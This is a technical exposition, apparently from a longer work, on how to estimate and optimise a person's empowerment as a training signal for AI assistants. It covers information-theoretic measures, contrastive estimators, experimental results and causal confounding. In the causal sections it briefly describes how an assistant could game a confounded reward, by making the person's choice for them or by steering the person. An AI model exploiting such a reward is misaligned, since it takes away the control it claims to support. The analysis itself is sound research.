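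Neuroscientists have met the same problem when measuring how much a neuron's response reveals about each stimulus. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* (2015) describes how weak evidence of a rare stimulus can increase an observer's uncertainty while moving their beliefs closer to the truth. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) calls a response misinformative if it raises uncertainty about the average outcome.

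*Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2018) compares several ways of measuring the information in each stimulus. In one example, a rat runs along a track while a brain cell fires at one location and is silent elsewhere. The firing rate at that location varies, so the response there can be more uncertain than the response averaged over the whole track. The fall in entropy is then negative, so the location ranks as the least informative by that measure but the most informative by relative entropy.

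Relative entropy is the only way of dividing the mutual information that never gives a negative value, and *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) uses it for that reason. The fall in entropy, however, is the only division that is fully additive. If an observer learns an action in two parts, such as the direction and then the speed, the two falls add up to the fall from learning both at once. Relative entropies generally don't add up this way. Bezzi notes that any weighted mixture of the two methods also averages to the mutual information, so there are infinitely many possible divisions.

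The choice between relative entropy and the fall in entropy makes no difference to an assistant that maximises the average over actions, but it matters when comparing the influence of individual actions. Relative entropy measures how far an action shifts the forecast from the average, and rare actions tend to score highly because the average already reflects habitual ones. The fall in entropy measures how predictable an action's outcome is compared with the person's overall future.

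### Futures as points in a polytope

The second form also has a geometric interpretation. With three possible future states, a forecast is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each corner of the triangle is a forecast that gives one state probability 1. The general name for this shape is a simplex. With only two possible states, such as the two rooms at the junction, the simplex is a line segment.

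*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* treats each action available to the person as a point in the simplex, given what both parties do afterwards. If the person mixes actions at random, the resulting forecast lies between those actions' points. All the possible mixtures fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the forecasts of individual actions. The human policy determines where in the polytope the average forecast lies. At the junction, the polytope is the segment on which the probability of the left-hand room runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The average is at 0.5 if the person picks evenly and at 0.82 if they pick left 90% of the time.

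The paper describes empowerment as the size or volume of this polytope, which grows when an assistant clears an obstacle from the person's path. More precisely, it defines size as the relative entropy between the average forecast and the points furthest from it, and its Remark 3.1 equates this largest divergence with the mutual information. Ordinary volume can't be the right measure. If a person in a world of three states can choose freely between two of them, the polytope is a line with no area, but the capacity is 1 bit. If each of three actions leads to its own state with probability 0.4 and to each of the others with probability 0.3, the polytope has an area, but the capacity is only 0.014 bits.

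### When the largest divergence equals the mutual information

The remark does not hold for an arbitrary human policy. The mutual information is an average of divergences, and an average equals its largest term only if all the terms that count are equal. With each door at the junction locked one time in ten, the two quantities move in opposite directions as the person's habit grows stronger:

| How often the person picks left | Mutual information (bits) | Largest divergence (bits) |
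|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 70% | 0.456 | 0.992 |
| 90% | 0.211 | 1.786 |
| 99% | 0.025 | 2.437 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.536 |

The polytope is the same in every row. In the last row, the largest divergence belongs to a move that the person never makes.

The remark does hold for a policy that achieves capacity. Moving a small amount of probability from one action to another changes the mutual information at a rate equal to the difference between their divergences. For the person who picks left 90% of the time, the difference is 1.786 − 0.036 = 1.750, so shifting one percentage point of their choices to the right adds about 0.017 bits. Such improvements run out when

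D( Pₖ(· | s, a) ‖ Pₖ(· | s) ) = C for every action the person uses, and

D( Pₖ(· | s, a) ‖ Pₖ(· | s) ) ≤ C for every action the person never uses,

where C is the capacity. *An Improved Lower Bound on Support Size of Capacity-Achieving Inputs* (2026) gives the condition in this form. It is known as the Kuhn-Tucker condition, and *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (2020) stresses that it is both necessary and sufficient. A policy that meets it achieves capacity, and every policy that achieves capacity meets it.

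The inequality covers actions that aren't worth using. Suppose the person at the junction can also stand still and let the assistant flip a fair coin to choose their room. If they pick left and right equally often, the average forecast is 0.5 for each room. Standing still gives the same forecast, so its divergence is zero. This is below the capacity of 0.531 bits, so the best policy never uses it.

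*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) introduced the original version of this picture, for skills. In that version, each point shows how often a complete policy visits each state. The paper proves that if the skill probabilities maximise the mutual information, all the skills in use have the same, maximal divergence from the average. Remark 3.1 applies this result to human actions but leaves out the condition. The omission matters because *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* states that the person need not be maximising mutual information.

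The assumption is also demanding. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the maximising distribution uses no more distinct skills than there are states, unless extra corners happen to have exactly the same divergence. In one of their examples with three states, it uses only two. If the skills are single actions, a person with hundreds of possible actions and three possible future states would ordinarily use at most three of those actions, and people have no reason to limit themselves in this way.

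At capacity, the average forecast is the centre of the polytope. Eysenbach and colleagues compare finding it to choosing a site for a facility so that the most distant customer is as close as possible, with relative entropy as the distance. Capacity is the distance between the centre and the most distant customer, which *On the Search Algorithm for the Output Distribution* (2016) calls the radius. The centre need not be halfway between the points. If the left-hand door is locked half the time and the right-hand door is never locked, the moves give the left-hand room probabilities of 0.5 and 0, and the centre is at 0.2, the average forecast that the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm converged to.

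If the average is anywhere else, at least one point is further away than the radius. The largest divergence is therefore at least the capacity, and the mutual information is at most the capacity. In every row of the last table, the junction's capacity of 0.531 bits lies between the values in the two columns, which are equal only when the person picks evenly. Estimating effective empowerment by the largest divergence would give the highest scores to the people with the most rigid habits. The training method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoids this error because its reward estimates the log ratio itself.

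An assistant can act differently depending on whether it maximises the size of the polytope or effective empowerment. Suppose it can stop locking one of the two doors, and the person picks left 90% of the time. Either choice lengthens the segment equally and raises capacity equally, so an assistant that maximises capacity has no reason to prefer one door. Effective empowerment rises from 0.211 to 0.390 bits if the assistant stops locking the left door, but only to 0.279 bits if it stops locking the right, so an assistant that maximises effective empowerment chooses the left door, which the person usually takes.

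## How is it estimated when both policies are fixed?

The formula for empowerment contains probabilities that an observer rarely knows, namely how often the person takes each action and where each action leads over K steps. If both policies stay fixed, the observer can watch ordinary interaction and record each state the person passes through, the action they take there and the state K steps later. These triples are random draws from the distribution the formula averages over, so no other data is needed.

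Estimating capacity also requires forecasts for actions that the person may seldom take, and a search for the mixture of actions that gives the highest mutual information. If a person always goes left at a junction, the record doesn't show what happens when they take the right-hand door, so the observer can't work out the capacity. The observer can still work out the effective empowerment, which is zero because the person's action never varies.

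### Counting

The simplest estimate replaces each probability with an observed frequency. Suppose the observer watches 40 visits to the junction by a person who picks evenly, while the assistant locks each door one time in ten:

| The person's move | Ends in the left-hand room | Ends in the right-hand room |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 19 | 2 |
| Right | 1 | 18 |

A left move ended in the left-hand room 19 of 21 times, and the person reached that room in 20 of all 40 visits. The log ratio for this cell is log₂((19/21)/(20/40)) = 0.856 bits. The average over the four cells, weighted by their counts, is 0.620 bits, compared with a true value of 0.531.

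Some of this error is due to chance, but estimates from counts are also too high on average. Suppose the assistant chose the room by flipping a coin, so the true value was zero. After 20 moves each way, the person might reach the left-hand room 12 times after going left and 8 times after going right, and the formula would give 0.029 bits. The opposite imbalance would also give 0.029 bits, so the errors don't cancel out.

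*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the size of the bias. An entropy computed from N observations is too low on average by roughly (number of possible outcomes − 1)/(2N) nats, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals 1.443 bits. Mutual information is the entropy of the action plus the entropy of the future state, minus the entropy of the pair. The pair has the most possible outcomes and therefore the largest shortfall. With A actions and G future states, the net effect is

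bias ≈ (A − 1)(G − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

For the 40 visits, this is 0.018 bits, and subtracting it lowers the estimate to 0.602 bits. The correction removes the average error over many such records, but not the random error in this particular one.

The bias grows quickly with the size of the table. For a person with five actions and 25 possible future states, 1,000 observations from one starting state give a bias of about 0.07 bits. Averaging over 25 starting states requires a separate table for each, so even 10,000 observations in total leave a bias of about 0.17 bits. Rarely visited states have the largest bias, and an assistant that compared states using these estimates would overrate them. The formula also assumes independent observations, but overlapping windows from one session share many events.

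The correction fails when the table has too many cells for the data. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied it to tables that record how a neural network divides up its inputs. The correction averaged 0.114 bits in well-filled tables, less than the variation between training runs. It averaged 3.739 bits in sparse tables and pushed some estimates as low as −3.169 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. Other standard corrections also failed in the sparse tables, but less obviously.

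The correction also depends on which future states are included in G. The review *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) points out that some possible outcomes will not have occurred yet, so counting only the observed ones makes the correction too small.

### Transition models and action decoders

Counting fails when the state is an image or a set of continuous measurements, because the same state rarely occurs twice. One early solution was to learn a model of the environment. Jung and colleagues used Gaussian process regression, a method that predicts a quantity together with its uncertainty. They fitted one predictor for each combination of action and state coordinate, using observed triples of state, action and next state. They drew simulated outcomes from the model and searched for the capacity with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. With fixed policies, the search would be unnecessary.

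For longer horizons, Jung and colleagues used the average prediction for each step as the input to the next and ignored the accumulated uncertainty. This makes the future look more predictable than it is, which tends to raise the estimate. They considered the error negligible because their horizons were short. They also added a little noise to simulations of deterministic systems. In a continuous world without noise, two actions almost always lead to slightly different places, so empowerment would be at its maximum everywhere. The amount of noise determines how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different.

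Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the model by predicting in the opposite direction. Because mutual information is symmetric, it also equals the fall in uncertainty about the action once the observer sees where it led. They trained a neural network, the decoder q, to guess the actions from the starting and final states. For a single action, this gives

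I(aₜ; sₜ₊ₖ | sₜ) ≥ H(aₜ | sₜ) + E[ log₂ q(aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ) ]

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound. It never exceeds the true value, and it equals the true value when the decoder's probabilities for the actions match the true ones. Otherwise it falls short by the average relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the decoder's. At the junction, when left and right are picked equally often, a person who ends up in the left-hand room went left with probability 0.9. A decoder that gives the matching move a probability of 0.9 therefore yields the true value, 0.531 bits. An underconfident decoder that gives it 0.7 yields 0.363 bits, and an overconfident one that gives it 0.99 yields 0.323 bits.

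Mohamed and Rezende wanted to estimate the capacity for sequences of actions, so they alternated between improving the decoder and adjusting the distribution over sequences. They tested the method in simulated rooms with at most 400 states, five actions and a horizon of five steps. Their networks received only images of 20 by 20 pixels. They compared the estimates with exact values from the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, and both peaked in the same locations, such as the centre of a large room. In an environment with two rooms, the correlation between the estimates and the exact values was 1.00 and R² was 0.90, which suggests that the estimates ranked the positions correctly but were somewhat off in size.

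Fixing the policies removes the search over distributions, leaving an ordinary prediction problem. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) writes the bound in this form, for one action and the state k steps later. The bound also contains the entropy of the action. An artificial agent can compute this from its own policy, but an assistant has to learn the person's habits. If the person goes left 90% of the time and the assistant believes they choose left and right equally often, the estimate is 0.742 bits even with a perfect decoder, while the true value is 0.211. With a poor model of the person's habits, the estimate is no longer a lower bound.

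### The spread of final states

Du and colleagues needed a method fast enough to train an assistant while a person played a game. They simulated several sequences of random actions from the current state and used the variance of the final states in place of empowerment. This variance is a proxy for capacity and doesn't use the person's own policy. It assumes the noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of the actions. For example, a dial that sets a random level however it is turned produces as much variance as a working dial, but its empowerment is zero.

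Variance also depends on distance. If someone can reliably reach either of two places ten metres apart, and each is equally likely, the variance is 25 square metres and the capacity is 1 bit. If they can reliably reach any of eleven equally likely places spaced evenly over the same distance, the variance falls to 10 square metres but the capacity rises to 3.46 bits.

In their grid experiment, Du and colleagues compared the proxy with a direct estimate, the logarithm of the number of distinct arrangements of person and blocks in 1,000 sampled trajectories. They tested both the layout with the person in the centre and one in which two blocks trapped the person in a corner. The person failed a trial if they hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

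| What guides the assistant | Corner: goal reached | Corner: average steps | Centre: goal reached | Centre: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reachable arrangements | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Spread of final states | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Full knowledge of the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

The proxy made the person slower, and in the corner arrangement the assistant occasionally blocked the goal. The proxy still compared well with goal inference, which succeeded in 92% of corner trials when its short list of goals lacked the true one.

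The second experiment used *Lunar Lander*, a video game where the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. An artificial copilot received the craft's position and motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the landing site, and could override the player. Its training reward depended on landing at the site. In one version, Du and colleagues added to this reward a small bonus for the spread of final positions in ten random simulations.

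They first tested the copilots with simulated pilots, each with a different handicap. The figures are the percentages of successful landings in 100 attempts, averaged over ten training runs with the best copilot:

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its previous action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
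| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Then 20 people aged 21 to 49 played the game. After 25 practice attempts, each person made 50 attempts with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. Du and colleagues varied the order so that practice would not favour either one. The average success rate was 17% without the bonus and 33% with it, a statistically significant difference. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the copilot with the bonus 6.4 for making parts of the task easier, against 5.55 for the other. They also reported more control with the bonus, at 4.7 against 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

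Participants said the copilot with the bonus steadied the craft but left them less control of the side thrusters. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. The experiment therefore supports a modest bonus for stability in this game. The bonus did not isolate the influence of the person's own choices, because the person and copilot steered the same craft and the simulations used random actions.

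### Learning to recognise the right future

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* estimates effective empowerment with contrastive learning, in which a neural network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. The method works as follows:

1. The person and the assistant interact, and the program stores the results. It then draws a batch of N examples, each consisting of a state s, the assistant's action aᴿ, the person's action aᴴ and a future state g, a random number of steps later.
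2. Three networks turn the examples into lists of numbers, called representations. The first, φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ), describes the present state and both actions. The second, φ′(s, aᴿ), leaves out the person's action, and the third, ψ(g), describes the future state.
3. The program multiplies two representations number by number and adds up the results. This dot product is a score for how well a future state fits a given present.
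4. The networks learn to give the true pairs higher scores than the mismatched ones. The training objective, InfoNCE, converts the scores for one present and all N futures into probabilities and takes the logarithm of the probability of the true future:

   log ( e^(φᵢ·ψᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(φᵢ·ψⱼ) )

   A second term does the reverse and identifies the true present for a given future. The program maximises the sum of both terms, and trains φ′ in the same way.
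5. After ideal training, the two scores are log ratios:

   φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ)·ψ(g) = log ( P(g | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / (C₁ P(g)) )

   φ′(s, aᴿ)·ψ(g) = log ( P(g | s, aᴿ) / (C₂ P(g)) )

P(g) is how often the future state occurs in the whole dataset, and C₁ and C₂ are unknown constants.
6. Subtracting the second score from the first removes P(g) and leaves the log ratio of the forecasts with and without the person's action, plus log(C₂/C₁).

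This example leaves out the assistant's action for now and returns to the person who goes left 90% of the time. If half of the future states in the data come from other parts of the building, the left-hand room makes up 41% of all the future states. Given a move to the left, the room is 0.9/0.41 times as likely as it is in the full data, a score of 1.134 bits. When the move isn't known, the ratio is 0.82/0.41, a score of 1 bit. The difference is 0.134 bits, the same as the log ratio in the forecasting contest, where only the two rooms counted.

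The two terms in InfoNCE also explain why the unknown offsets are constants. Adding the same amount to every score for one present doesn't change the choice among futures, but it can change the choice among presents. The reverse is true of adding the same amount to every score for one future. An offset therefore leaves both choices unchanged only if it is the same for all pairs.

The assistant receives the difference between the scores as a reward:

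r = (φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) − φ′(s, aᴿ))·ψ(g)

The program then alternates between collecting experience, updating the representations and improving the assistant by reinforcement learning. Adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends when the person reaches their goal, the constant can favor longer or shorter episodes. With the constant included, the score is also not an amount of empowerment in bits.

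The reward is noisy because it depends on which future state the program happens to draw. The paper derives a version that averages over future states, assuming their representations follow a Gaussian distribution, but this version worked less well in practice.

### Tests on a grid and in a kitchen

The first test of the contrastive method extends the grid experiment by Du and colleagues from two blocks to five, seven and ten. With two blocks, the contrastive method and the spread proxy eventually earned similar rewards, although the contrastive method learned more slowly. With more blocks, the contrastive method did significantly better, and the proxy earned less reward than an assistant that acted at random. The results are averages over 20 training runs.

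The paper also tests whether the assistant needs to plan ahead. An assistant that considered only the immediate reward did much worse than one that gave weight to later rewards (γ = 0.9).

The second test uses *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated person is a policy trained to imitate recorded play, and the assistant moves ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The table gives the average game reward in three kitchens:

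| Kitchen | Contrastive method | Reward inference | Spread of final states | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The contrastive method did best everywhere, but a random assistant was a surprisingly strong baseline. In Cramped Room, the random assistant scored 69.26, far above the assistants that used reward inference or the spread proxy. The contrastive method scored 32% higher than the random assistant there and 21% higher in Asymmetric Advantages. It scored 40% higher in Coordination Ring, but all the scores there were low, and the average covers only five training runs.

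The paper illustrates the learned behaviour with a scene from the coordination ring in which the assistant follows the person's lead. It waits for the person to put an onion in a pot and then adds one to the same pot, although another pot is nearly full and would take the least work to finish.

These scores show that the learned reward can produce useful help for simulated people, but the experiments did not include real people. The scores do not show how accurately the method estimates empowerment. Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates with exact values in small room environments, but this paper makes no such comparison. It reports that the estimate soon became positive during training and stayed positive, which is weak evidence of accuracy because the estimate includes an unknown constant.

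### What knowing the assistant's action changes

Both φ and φ′ include the assistant's current action. The method therefore estimates I(aᴴ; g | s, aᴿ), the information that the person's action gives about g once the state and the assistant's action are known. The definition of effective empowerment does not condition on the assistant's action. The paper's derivation drops that action between the two log ratios and the final result, although the reward still includes it.

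Suppose a lamp has two buttons, one for the person and one for the assistant, and lights up if exactly one of them is pressed. This rule is called exclusive-or. The person presses half the time, and the assistant flips a coin to decide. The results are:

| The person | The assistant | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Does not press | Does not press | Off |
| Does not press | Presses | On |
| Presses | Does not press | On |
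| Presses | Presses | Off |

The lamp lights up half the time whatever the person does, so their action alone provides 0 bits of information about it. An observer who knows only the assistant's action has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, and learning the person's action removes it. The conditional value is therefore 1 bit, even though the person cannot choose whether the lamp lights up.

When the two parties act independently in each state, this condition can raise the value but never lower it:

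I(aᴴ; g | s, aᴿ) = I(aᴴ; g | s) + I(aᴴ; aᴿ | s, g)

The last term measures how much the two actions reveal about each other once the result is known, and it can't be negative. In the lamp example it is one bit, because someone who knows that the lamp is on can deduce either action from the other. If the assistant saw the person's move and copied it, the equation would no longer hold, and the conditional value would be zero because the assistant's action would already reveal the person's.

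The difference also affects less contrived cases. At the junction, both doors are open 80% of the time, and one is locked the rest of the time. If a person picks each door equally often, an observer who knows whether both are open gains 1 bit from the person's move when they are and nothing when one is locked, for an average of 0.8 bits.

| Situation | Without the assistant's action (bits) | Given the assistant's action (bits) |
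|---|---|---|
| Lamp, assistant flips a coin | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp, assistant never presses | 1 | 1 |
| Junction, person picks evenly | 0.531 | 0.800 |
| Junction, person goes left 90% of the time | 0.211 | 0.375 |

An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would stop flipping the coin, since that would raise the value from 0 to 1 bit. With the conditional version, it gains nothing by becoming predictable. But the condition includes only the current action, so later unpredictability still reduces the value over a longer horizon.

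The paper also tested the method on the grid without conditioning on the assistant's action. Performance fell, most clearly with many blocks. According to the paper, knowing the action removes noise and makes the true future easier to recognise. This is a practical reason to include the action, but doing so changes the quantity being estimated. The conditional value suits a person who sees the assistant's move before choosing their own, which does not happen in the two-party decision process.

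### How much data an estimate needs

InfoNCE can also estimate mutual information directly, as log₂ N plus the average log probability of the true future, where N is the batch size. Since a log probability is never positive, the estimate can't exceed log₂ N, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses the learned scores instead, so this limit doesn't apply directly to its reward, but the scores still have to represent rare futures accurately.

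A more general limit applies to every guaranteed lower bound. Suppose the future states that follow one action never appear in N samples of the person's other futures. They might still occur there with probability 1/N, since an event that rare has at least a one-in-four chance of being absent from the samples. The relative entropy would then be at most ln N nats, so a bound that must hold in this case cannot exceed that value. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that a high-confidence lower bound needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the mutual information.

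The exact ceiling depends on what data the estimator receives. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider an estimator that receives N pairs, such as actions and future states, and makes no assumptions about their distribution. If the estimator's lower bound is valid with 99% confidence, the bound will almost always be below 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 47 bits for a million pairs.

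A person with five possible actions has at most 2.32 bits of empowerment, so such limits hardly matter. They matter more when the signal is a long sequence of actions or a passage of text. Ten steps with five choices each can carry up to 23.2 bits, and guaranteeing that value under the simple ln N limit would require almost ten million samples.

Rare events also make the unknown constants hard to recover. In principle, averaging e^(φ·ψ(g)) over random future states gives 1/C₁, but a few future states with very high scores can dominate the average. If they don't appear in the sample, the estimate of 1/C₁ is far too low.

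McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating the two entropies separately. One model learns to predict the future state with the action and another learns to predict it without. The estimate is the second model's loss minus the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, so the difference can err in either direction. It overstates empowerment if the model without the action is further from its best possible loss than the other model is, and understates it in the opposite case. Testing both models on new data prevents them from lowering their losses by memorising the training examples.

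*Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* uses a similar, recent estimator to train a robot's own policy in simulation. One model forecasts the next state from the current state and action, using a single bell-shaped distribution. A second model forecasts it from the current state alone, using a combination of ten such distributions because different actions can lead to separate groups of states. The estimate is the relative entropy between the two forecasts. It is exact for one step if the models are exact, but approximate for longer horizons. The paper prioritises speed over accuracy and notes that modelling errors can draw the robot towards states where its actions increase uncertainty.

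For coding assistants, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* goes further and works with an estimate of entropy alone.

### When either policy changes

All of these estimates apply to the policies that produced the data. Empowerment depends on both policies, so if either one changes, an estimate from old data can be wrong no matter how much data there is.

Suppose the observer has an equal number of records from two periods at the junction. The person picks evenly in the first period and goes left 90% of the time in the second. The assistant locks each door one time in ten throughout. In the combined data, the person goes left 70% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.456 bits. This is higher than both the current value of 0.211 bits and the average of the two periods, 0.371 bits, because mixing the data produces a 70% rate that the person didn't have in either period.

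The assistant can cause the same problem by learning. If it starts by locking each door one time in ten and later leaves both open, the empowerment of a person who picks each door equally often rises from 0.531 bits to 1 bit. An estimate from equal amounts of old and new data would be 0.714 bits, so the assistant would receive too little credit for the improvement.

When empowerment is the training reward, each update to the assistant changes the quantity that the representations are supposed to estimate, and people may adapt to the assistant at the same time. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* therefore alternates between updating the representations and updating the policy. The paper lists the assistant's need to learn from its own trial and error as a limitation, and proposes looking for ways to use data from other policies.

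*Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* reduces one source of delay. Its robot draws 256 possible actions from its ordinary policy and uses the current estimate to favour those with higher empowerment, so it does not have to learn the long-term value of a changing empowerment bonus. The two forecasting models can still lag behind the policy because they learn from stored experience.

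Discarding old data keeps an estimate current but leaves fewer observations. With five actions, 25 future states and 25 starting states, cutting 10,000 observations to the latest 2,000 would raise the approximate counting bias from 0.17 to 0.87 bits. With so few observations, the usual bias correction is unreliable. If empowerment is being measured rather than used as a training reward, the observer can stop updating the assistant, wait for the person's habits to stabilize, and then collect new data for the estimate.

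## Does predicting the future from a person's action show that the person controls it?

Even an exact value for effective empowerment measures only how well the person's action predicts the future state. An action can predict an outcome without causing it, just as a falling barometer predicts rain. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues called mutual information acausal because it is the same in both directions. They regarded channel capacity as causal because it requires complete control over the input.

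Their diagram of the calculation has no arrow from the state of the world to the actions, and they describe such an agent as having "free will". Tiomkin and colleagues describe the same step as an intervention. The calculation cuts the link between what the agent senses and what it does, and replaces the agent's actions with ones set only by the calculation. If the future varies with those actions, they must be the cause.

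This argument assumes that the channel table is causal. If an observer fills in the table from ordinary behaviour, it may contain coincidences, and maximising over the action probabilities won't remove them. The table has to give the chance of each future state when someone sets the action from outside, regardless of the person's reasons. In Judea Pearl's causal notation, this is P(g | s, do(a)) rather than P(g | s, a).

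### When prediction amounts to influence

The two forecasts agree if the state s contains everything that affects both the action and the future. The two-party decision process meets this condition by assumption, because the state fully describes the world and each policy depends only on the state. If a person at the junction chooses each move with equal probability, the state does not determine the move, and whatever does determine it affects the world only through the move. The person's randomness then works like the coin toss in a randomised trial, so the mutual information measures real influence.

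*Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) builds a test for robots on this idea. An agent controls an object in a given state if the object's next state depends on the agent's action. If this dependence appears under one randomised policy, it appears under every policy that gives each action some probability, so its absence under any such policy means the agent has no control. Finding no dependence under a policy that leaves out some actions does not rule out control. Seitzer and colleagues therefore compute the mutual information between the action and the object's next state as if the action were chosen uniformly at random, whichever policy produced the data.

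The score was tested on two simulated tasks, one in which the agent slides an object by bumping into it and one in which a robot arm picks an object up. Given one state where the agent had influence over the object and one where it didn't, the score ranked the first higher almost every time in the sliding task and 97% of the time in the arm task. A score based on entropy alone did so 96% and 84% of the time. For the arm, the correct answers came from an approximate rule about how far it could move in one step.

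An arm moving away from a nearby object still counts as in control, because a different action would have touched the object. The test therefore identifies situations where the agent has influence, but it cannot identify individual actions as causes.

When the actions are a person's, it is hard to describe the state completely. Suppose a person draws the curtains every evening, just before a timer turns the heating on. If the state description leaves out the time, drawing the curtains predicts the heating without causing it. *Breaking Habits* (2025) calls a related problem policy confounding. An agent that keeps to its usual route always has a key by the time it reaches a certain place, so a simplified description can record the place and omit the key. That description fails when the agent takes another route. Only a description that includes every cause of rewards and transitions is guaranteed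 to hold whatever the agent does. An assistant that learns a compressed description from one person's habits has no such guarantee.

### The hidden-goal button

A person wants a lamp to turn either red or blue. The two goals are equally likely, and the state does not include which one the person has. The person uses two panels in turn, each with a red button and a blue one. The first panel is disconnected, and the second sets the lamp. Both times, the person presses the colour they want. An observer who sees the first press can predict the lamp's final colour with certainty, so over two steps that press has an effective empowerment of 1 bit, although it has no effect on the lamp.

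Randomising the press exposes the error. A coin now chooses the button on the first panel, and the person still chooses on the second:

| The person's goal | First panel (coin) | Second panel (person) | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Red | Blue | Red | Red |
| Blue | Red | Blue | Blue |
| Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |

When a coin flip determines the button, the lamp turns red half the time with either button, so the information falls from 1 bit to 0. On the second panel, the coin flip also determines the lamp's color, so the information stays at 1 bit.

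The hidden cause can also be the assistant. Suppose the assistant recommends one of the two rooms at random and then locks the door to the other, and the person always follows the recommendation. If the recorded state omits the recommendation, the person's move predicts the room perfectly and the estimate is 1 bit. But the person would end up in the recommended room even if a coin chose the move. An assistant trained on this estimate would receive the maximum reward for making the decision itself. The two-party decision process rules this out by having both parties choose independently in each state, but the problem can still occur when the state description is incomplete.

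### Interventions, adjustment and direction

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, define a quantity that corrects the error directly. Information flow keeps the frequency p(a) with which the person takes each action but uses the forecasts for actions set from outside:

I(a → g) = Σ p(a) P(g | do(a)) log₂ ( P(g | do(a)) / Σ p(a′) P(g | do(a′)) )

The first sum is over actions and future states, and the sum in the denominator is over actions. The value is 0 bits for the first press and 1 bit for the second.

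Ay and Polani compare measuring information flow to tracing a river with dye. If noise injected into a system is unrelated to anything else in it, the noise will turn up only where information flows. But amounts of information do not add up the way volumes of water do, so injecting noise into a running system does not directly measure the flow in the undisturbed system. Ay and Polani instead calculate the effect of an intervention from a causal model.

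With a real person, each randomised press also takes a choice away. Adjustment can avoid this if the observer knows the goals in past records. The observer makes a separate forecast for each goal w and averages the forecasts according to how common the goals are:

P(g | do(a)) = Σ P(w) P(g | a, w)

If the person presses the wrong colour on the first panel one time in ten, the first press gives 0.531 bits of information about the lamp. But among people who want red, the lamp turns red after either button, so the adjusted forecast is 0.5 for both buttons and the information is zero. If nobody ever presses the wrong colour, the records contain no case of a person who wants red and presses blue, so the adjustment is impossible and only an experiment can settle the question.

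Pearl's back-door criterion specifies when such an adjustment is valid, and Raginsky (2011) restated it in terms of information in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*. *Directed Information* (2026) presents the result as two conditions: the adjustment variables must not be effects of the action, and once they are known, there must be no directed information from the outcome to the action.

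Directed information alone solves only the problem of feedback, as with the umbrella and the rain. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (2009) shows that mutual information between two sequences is the sum of a forward flow and a feedback flow, and directed information includes only the forward flow. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines plasticity as the flow from an agent's observations to its actions and proves that it equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. An assistant rewarded for total mutual information could therefore increase it by steering the person.

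In the hidden-goal case, directed information gives the right total if the record includes both presses. Together they provide 1 bit about the lamp, whereas adding their separate values would give 2 bits, because the first press adds nothing once the second is known. But if a colleague with the same goal operates the second panel and the record contains only the first person's press, directed information from that press to the lamp is 1 bit, which is the same error as before.

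Conditioning on the past removes only the common causes that the past contains. Hadi's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* reports an example from a talk by Abel, a co-author of the plasticity paper. If an early blue signal turns everything after it blue, the calculation has to condition on that signal to avoid a false link between the later events. A private goal leaves no such signal to condition on, so a false link it creates can remain. Abel was also cautious about equating directed information with causation in Pearl's sense. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) lists postulates that a measure of causal strength should satisfy and finds that directed information and information flow both violate them in networks of three variables or fewer.

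### Settled people and coin flippers

Adding the goal to the state removes the false bit at the disconnected panel, but it also removes the true bit at the working one:

| Measure | Disconnected panel (bits) | Working panel (bits) |
|---|---|---|
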